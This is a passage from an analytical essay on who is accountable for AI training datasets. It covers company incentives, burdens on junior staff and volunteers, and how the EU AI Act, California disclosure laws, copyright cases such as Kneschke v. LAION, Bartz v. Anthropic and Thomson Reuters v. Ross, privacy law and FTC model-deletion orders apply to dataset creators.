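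A company that cares only about its reputation could have a strong incentive to keep its data secret instead of checking it. Suppose that a scraped dataset has an 80% chance of containing a serious fault, and that careful checking cuts this to 20%. Suppose also that outsiders discover a fault half the time if the dataset is open and one time in 50 if it is secret. The chance of a scandal is then 40% for an unchecked open dataset, 10% for a checked open one, and 1.6% for an unchecked secret one.

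This argument justifies demanding more of secret datasets, but it is a weak reason to demand less of open ones. Other companies may also have the passports found in CommonPool, but that doesn't help the people they belong to, and openness did not excuse distributing links to abuse images. A creator who publishes a flawed dataset at least gives critics the information they need, while a company that publishes nothing has not begun to be accountable. Critics could therefore give creators credit for disclosing and fixing faults, and not assume that data they can't see is any better.

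Companies also gain a lot from open data. Amazon employees asked McAuley questions about the Amazon reviews dataset, which they probably used while they waited for permission to use the company's internal data. A creator of GLUE thought datasets were probably worth more to industry than to universities. Companies that use open datasets could reasonably pay for checking and maintaining them, which would make openness less of a burden for volunteers.

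The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers who are dividing up duties to consider how an AI system reaches the public. For datasets, this would mean that someone who gives data away, and so loses control of it, has more duties before release, while someone who grants access case by case has continuing duties.

### Blaming junior staff

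Accountability can also fall on the people with the least power. Widder and Nafus found that teams often left ethics paperwork to contractors. One contractor had written a team's first model card, a document that describes a model much as a datasheet describes a dataset. In another case, a woman felt stuck with the administrative work before each release, which nobody else wanted. When something goes wrong, the person who filled in the form is easy to identify. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend naming an owner for every document, which could make this worse if managers don't also give the owners authority.

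Zhao and colleagues put changes to law, funding and institutions ahead of individual duties. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of research on putting responsible AI into practice, lists lack of power to act among the common barriers. But if only these larger systems are responsible, a manager who ignored a warning can blame them too.

A better rule is to assign responsibility according to authority. If the person who signed a testing report could not have delayed the release, critics should question whoever could. Cooper and colleagues allow for this, since they think company officers may be accountable because of their position even when they did not directly cause the harm. Junior staff still have a duty to truthfully record the problems they find. An employer who punishes them for doing so becomes responsible for what follows.

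### Sharing the duties

Peng and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among those who can help, whether or not they are to blame. Creators would write clearer licences, control access and keep monitoring how people use the data. Conference committees would require authors to name their datasets, justify choosing them and confirm that they followed the terms. The committees might also review plans for a dataset before anyone collects it, when changes are easier to make.

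Users would obey the licence, read the documentation and decide whether the data suits their purpose. Other researchers would study older datasets without waiting for a scandal. Spreading the work this widely need not bring back the problem of many hands, because each group has its own task. For example, a conference can reject a paper that uses a withdrawn dataset even if the dataset's creators have disappeared.

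Peng and colleagues admit that their plan adds to the burden on dataset creators, who told them that data work was already undervalued and that more duties might discourage people from doing it. They think some tension between ethics and convenience is unavoidable, but that better rewards for creating datasets would reduce it. Their plan assumes that everyone is willing to cooperate, and it doesn't cover callous or malicious users, or the use of datasets outside research. Peng and colleagues suggest that it may take government policy to make companies disclose which datasets they used to build their products.

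## What the law asks of those who make datasets

Governments have started to regulate training data, but the newest laws mostly apply to companies that train or sell models, not to the people who made the datasets. Older copyright and privacy laws cover anyone who copies a protected work or collects personal information, so they can apply to a dataset creator who has never trained a model.

| Law | Whom it binds | Could a team that only makes and releases a dataset break it? |
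|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: data quality in high-risk systems | The company that puts the system on the market | No |
| EU AI Act: public summary of training content | The developer of a general-purpose model | No |
| California's AB 2013: disclosure of training data | The developer of a generative AI system | No |
| Copyright law | Anyone who copies a protected work | Yes |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone who decides why and how to use personal data | Yes |
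| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger for-profit businesses | Only if the team is part of one |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Private people and organisations that scan faces | Yes |

### Data quality in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets standards for the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, lending and policing, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. *Article 10*, which the European Commission publishes online in its current form, requires these data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Whether they are representative depends on the system's purpose and the people it will be used on.

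Companies must also examine where the data came from, how annotators labelled it, which biases could hurt people and what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The last requirement covers the mistake in the American hospital software that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. A company selling such a tool in Europe as a high-risk system would have to state that assumption and check it for bias.

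The duty falls on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. It affects dataset creators indirectly, because a provider that has to know how annotators did their work must ask whoever employed them. Another article of the Act requires the provider and any outside firm that supplies tools, services or components for the system to set out, in a written agreement, the information the provider needs. A labelling company clearly sells a service, but it is less clear whether a finished dataset is a "component", since the article doesn't mention datasets.

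In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that allow fines for breaking this rule, but only for "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes importers and distributors of AI systems but not suppliers of data, so the company that bought the data would probably pay the fine. Suppliers who release their components free under an open-source licence do not have to sign anything. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says only that such developers "should be encouraged" to publish documents such as datasheets.

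The data-quality rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, so the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems already on sale before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool trained on unbalanced data could therefore stay legal under the Act as long as its maker doesn't significantly change its design, though laws against discrimination would still apply.

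The amendments also widened an exception that helps providers test for bias. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. Providers may use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do, and since July 2026 the exception has also covered AI systems that are not high-risk. But they must not pass the data to anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Someone building a benchmark for other people to use can't meet those conditions and needs another legal basis, such as the consent that Sony AI obtained for FHIBE.

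### Public summaries of training data

A second set of duties in the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 53*, their developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but not from these two duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as a way to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

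According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out the form for the summary. Developers describe public datasets, licensed data, scraped data, user data and synthetic data separately. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they took, and smaller companies list fewer.

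Model developers must name a public dataset in their training data summary only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of that type. Suppose a company trained an image model on LAION-5B, which has 5.8 billion images, and MS-Celeb-1M, a withdrawn collection of about 10 million pictures of faces. The threshold would be about 174 million images, so the company would have to name LAION-5B but could cover MS-Celeb-1M in a general description. A size threshold keeps the summary short, but it can leave out the name of a small dataset that causes a lot of concern.

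Even so, the summaries should show whether popular commercial models were trained on CommonPool, which Hong and colleagues could not determine. That would let a dataset's creators see who is using it and let critics see which companies to question. The European AI Office has had its full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery reported when the amendments passed. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

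California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires similar information. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post a summary of its training data. The summary must cover where the datasets came from, who owns them, roughly how many items they hold, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and when the data was collected. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

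Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop AB 2013 days before it took effect, arguing that the summaries would give away trade secrets and that the state was forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The trade-secret argument has some force against disclosing sources that a company worked to find, but very little against disclosing whether the data contains personal information.

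A second Californian bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. It stalled in 2025 and was back before the state Senate in June 2026. That month, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt that nobody could comply with it. The US Copyright Office has no list of registered works that a computer can search. Software companies can register code without making it public. People who post poems on forums rarely mention whether they have registered them. The bill exempts universities and governments but not hobbyists or nonprofits, and Mullin expects large companies to cope best because they can hire lawyers.

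The objection is convincing for pages scraped from the open web, since developers have no catalogue of them to check. It is weaker for books, films and recorded music, which usually carry a title and a publisher. A bill limited to those works, or one that made developers answer when an owner asks about a particular work, would be much easier to obey. Either version would also depend on dataset creators keeping a record of their sources, though it wouldn't require them to keep one.

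### Copying to build a dataset: Kneschke v. LAION

Copyright law applies to dataset creators and model developers alike. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission or an exception. The clearest ruling about a dataset creator comes from Germany, where the photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in LAION's data. LAION had published only a link to the picture, but while building the dataset it had downloaded the picture from a photo agency's website and used software to check that the picture matched its caption. Kneschke sued over that download.

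EU copyright law has two exceptions that allow copying works to analyse them by computer. Research organisations can copy anything they have lawful access to. Everyone else can too, unless the owner has reserved the right. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable.

In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the research exception protected LAION, because it was a nonprofit that gave its dataset away. The exception applied even though companies also used the data. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, but the court saw no proof that the company controlled LAION or got privileged access to its results.

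In December 2025 an appeal court agreed and held that the general exception also protected LAION. The photo agency's terms banned automated programs, but the ban was written in ordinary English, and the judges were not persuaded that software could read and act on such a ban in 2021, when LAION made the copy. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

The ruling is good news for nonprofit dataset creators in Germany, but it covers only copying pictures for analysis, not publishing them. The courts also didn't decide whether companies may train models on the pictures. A company that runs LAION's download script makes its own copies and can't use the researchers' exception. It has to rely on the general exception, so it must respect owners who have opted out in a machine-readable form. Software has also become much better at reading ordinary language since 2021, so a creator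 who ignored the same terms today might lose.

### Pirated books: Bartz v. Anthropic

In the United States the main defence to a copyright claim is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original, and whether it damages the original's market.

Three authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, starting with Books3, and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup held that keeping this library was not fair use, whatever the company later did with it.

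This case matters more to dataset creators than most cases do, because the part Anthropic lost was about gathering and storing data. By the same reasoning, someone who assembles a pirated collection can be liable before anyone trains a model on it.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls it the biggest copyright settlement in history. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, the range runs from about $360 million to $72 billion, which explains why Anthropic chose to pay even though it had won on the question of training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, and the deal gave it no licence for future training.

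If a tenth of the 196,640 books in Books3 qualified for these awards, whoever compiled it would owe a minimum of nearly $15 million. Few volunteers could pay that, so a lawsuit would ruin them without compensating the authors. The authors have good reason to instead sue a rich company that used the data.

American courts often ask whether a company could foresee a harm and knew about it. VandeHei and Allen note that companies that warn frankly about risks therefore create evidence against themselves, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. A datasheet that calls the presence of sensitive data "highly likely", as CommonPool's does, could also be used as evidence against the dataset's creators. But a court could treat an honest warning as a sign of care, and lawyers for AI companies will argue that it should.

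### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeal court to rule on AI training considered a dataset of questions and answers. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine for legal research. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026), Ross's dispute with Thomson Reuters began well before most lawyers had heard of AI. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence for the material on Westlaw, its legal database, and that Ross then got the material through a contractor, LegalEase.

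LegalEase's lawyers wrote thousands of legal questions, each with better and worse answers from court judgments. They worked with Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case, and had instructions not to copy them word for word. But many questions stayed close to the headnotes' wording.

In Thomson Reuters's case against Ross, the trial judge first thought a jury should decide, but he later ruled for Thomson Reuters on most points (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). He considered Ross's use of the headnotes not transformative because the company took them to build a competing product. The ABA Journal puts the number of infringed headnotes at 2,243.

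On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that ruling and rejected the fair use defence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. It also held that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that this misapplies the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a sentence that is close to the only way of stating an idea. The objection has some appeal for headnotes, since there are only so many ways to summarise a rule of law accurately in one line.

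The Third Circuit judges called the Westlaw dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. They stressed that it didn't involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once. The ruling may not carry over, because a chatbot that writes essays competes with its sources less directly than one legal search engine competes with another.

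The case shows that a team that hires people to write examples, as developers do when they fine-tune language models, can infringe copyright if the writers stay too close to a source. Hiring a contractor didn't protect Ross, which had shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters had already sued the contractor, LegalEase, for breaking its Westlaw contract.

### Personal data and the "publicly available" exemption

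The GDPR applies directly to dataset creators. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a face or a name in a caption, and binds whoever decides why and how to use it. That person needs a legal basis, must tell people about the collection unless this would take disproportionate effort, and must answer requests for deletion. Information on the web is still protected. LAION told the person whose medical records had leaked that it hosted none of the images. This is a weak legal answer in Europe, because the law binds whoever decided to collect the data, and a creator who downloads images to score them has used them.

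American privacy law is much narrower. California's Consumer Privacy Act, one of the strongest state laws, exempts "publicly available" information, which includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. Most other states with general privacy laws have a similar exemption.

Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink the exemption for "publicly available" information so that it puts real limits on AI built from indiscriminate scraping. Their audit shows how badly the exemption fits scraped data. It covers a résumé that a job seeker posted for employers, but it shouldn't cover a leaked passport, which was never lawfully public. A scraper collects both in the same way, without anyone looking at them, and it is hard to see what a company can "reasonably believe" about a picture that nobody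 there has seen.

Without the exemption, a biographer, a newspaper archive or a search engine might need to satisfy the wishes of everyone they mention, and American courts strongly protect people who repeat public facts. The problem is that a rule suited to people who publish particular facts also covers people who copy billions of items. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for the first group and grant it to bulk collectors only if they have searched for plainly private documents, such as passports and medical records. Such a search wouldn't help the job seeker, who objects to her data being used for a new purpose. Protecting her would take a rule closer to Europe's, which limits the uses of data as well as access to it.

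### Scraped faces

Regulators have acted most firmly against datasets of faces. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a search engine that lets the police identify strangers. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They also ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people living in their countries and to delete those it had. Because the authorities objected to the collection itself, a company that collected and sold the photographs without offering a search service would have faced similar action.

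In the United States the most effective law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private organisations to get written consent before recording the geometry of someone's face. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 if the breach was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Clearview couldn't afford to settle its class action in cash, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the victims a 23% stake in the company. Several state attorneys general objected to this arrangement, under which the victims will get more if Clearview prospers.

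IBM created a dataset of faces from Flickr, measured the faces, and shared the results with researchers, including some at Microsoft and Amazon. Two Illinois men whose pictures were in the dataset sued all three companies. A judge in Illinois let the case against IBM go ahead. In 2022 a judge in Washington State ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, because whatever they had done with the dataset had not happened mainly in Illinois. This is a rare case in which a dataset's creator was easier to sue than its users.

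### Orders to delete models

A company that deletes unlawful data can still keep most of the benefit if it keeps the model it trained on that data. To prevent this, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete the models as well. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the rule that makes wrongdoers give up their profits.

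Everalbum ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, it took millions of faces from its users' pictures, combined them with faces from public datasets, and trained a face recognition system that it offered to businesses. It had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but this was not true for most of them. The 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had collected without consent, and any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' pictures.

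The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against the owner of a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental permission, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had wrongly accused customers after using face recognition to look for shoplifters.

The words "in whole or in part" mean that a company that trains a model on ten datasets loses the whole model if one of them is unlawful. That gives the company a strong reason to check where each dataset came from, which a fine on the dataset's creator would not. The remedy can also be disproportionate. Deleting a model trained on 12.8 billion images because a few thousand were passports would destroy a lot of lawful work. A regulator might do better to order the company to remove the scans and retrain, or to prove that the model can't reproduce them.

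European regulators have similar powers. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that those authorities can order the deletion of a dataset or even of a model developed with unlawfully used data. It also said that companies deploying a model trained by someone else should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, if the model still contains personal data. A dataset creator's breach of the law can therefore have consequences for the developer and the deployer. Licence terms are also supposed to pass to later users of the data, but they rarely do.

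Each FTC order binds only the company that signed it, not others that obtain the data, and the companies in these cases had all collected the data themselves. If a university unlawfully released a dataset of faces and forty companies trained on it, the regulator would have to identify all forty and bring a case against each.

### Research, volunteers and creators abroad

Many of the best-known datasets come from universities, and the law is often more lenient toward research. The AI Act exempts models and systems developed only for scientific research, according to Eduverse's copy of the Act's opening chapter, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The GDPR relaxes some duties for researchers. California's privacy law covers only businesses, and the FTC has little power over genuine nonprofits. The Illinois law excludes state and local government bodies, which include public universities.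 Judges have also found several private universities exempt from it because they handle student loans and so count as financial institutions.

American rules on research with human subjects also have a "publicly available" exemption, under which an ethics board doesn't need to review a study in full if the study only reuses identifiable information that anyone can get. A professor can therefore scrape a million faces without oversight from a privacy regulator or an ethics board. The exemptions rest on the assumption that research stays in the university, but a dataset that anyone can download doesn't stay there. Lawmakers could tie the exemptions to controlled access, so that a team would lose them by putting its data on a public website instead of sharing it only with other researchers.

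Volunteers have fewer exemptions than they may think. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, but in 2003 the EU's highest court held that the same exemption in an earlier law didn't protect a Swedish church volunteer who had put her colleagues' details on a website, where anybody could read them. The same goes for someone who publishes a dataset from their bedroom. But a regulator may be unable to find that person, and a group that has dissolved can't delete anything. Kneschke could sue LAION because it is a registered association with an address.

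From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. This gives people injured by defective AI another way to claim compensation, without having to prove negligence. The maker of a defective component is also liable. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and they don't treat information as a product. A court will have to decide whether a dataset is a component or information.

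Being outside Europe shields dataset creators from the AI Act more than it shields model developers. The Act covers any company that places a system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American developer must therefore publish its training-data summary to offer its model in Europe, but the requirement does not apply to the American team that made the dataset, because it sells nothing there.

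Copyright law, too, usually applies only within a country's borders. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over millions of photographs, but during the 2025 trial it dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain.

Privacy regulators claim authority over foreign companies too. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and a tribunal cancelled the fine because the company's customers were foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal overturned that decision and ruled that monitoring people in Britain can bring a foreign company under British law. Collecting fines is harder, because Clearview has no office in Europe. After the Dutch authority also fined Clearview, it began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.
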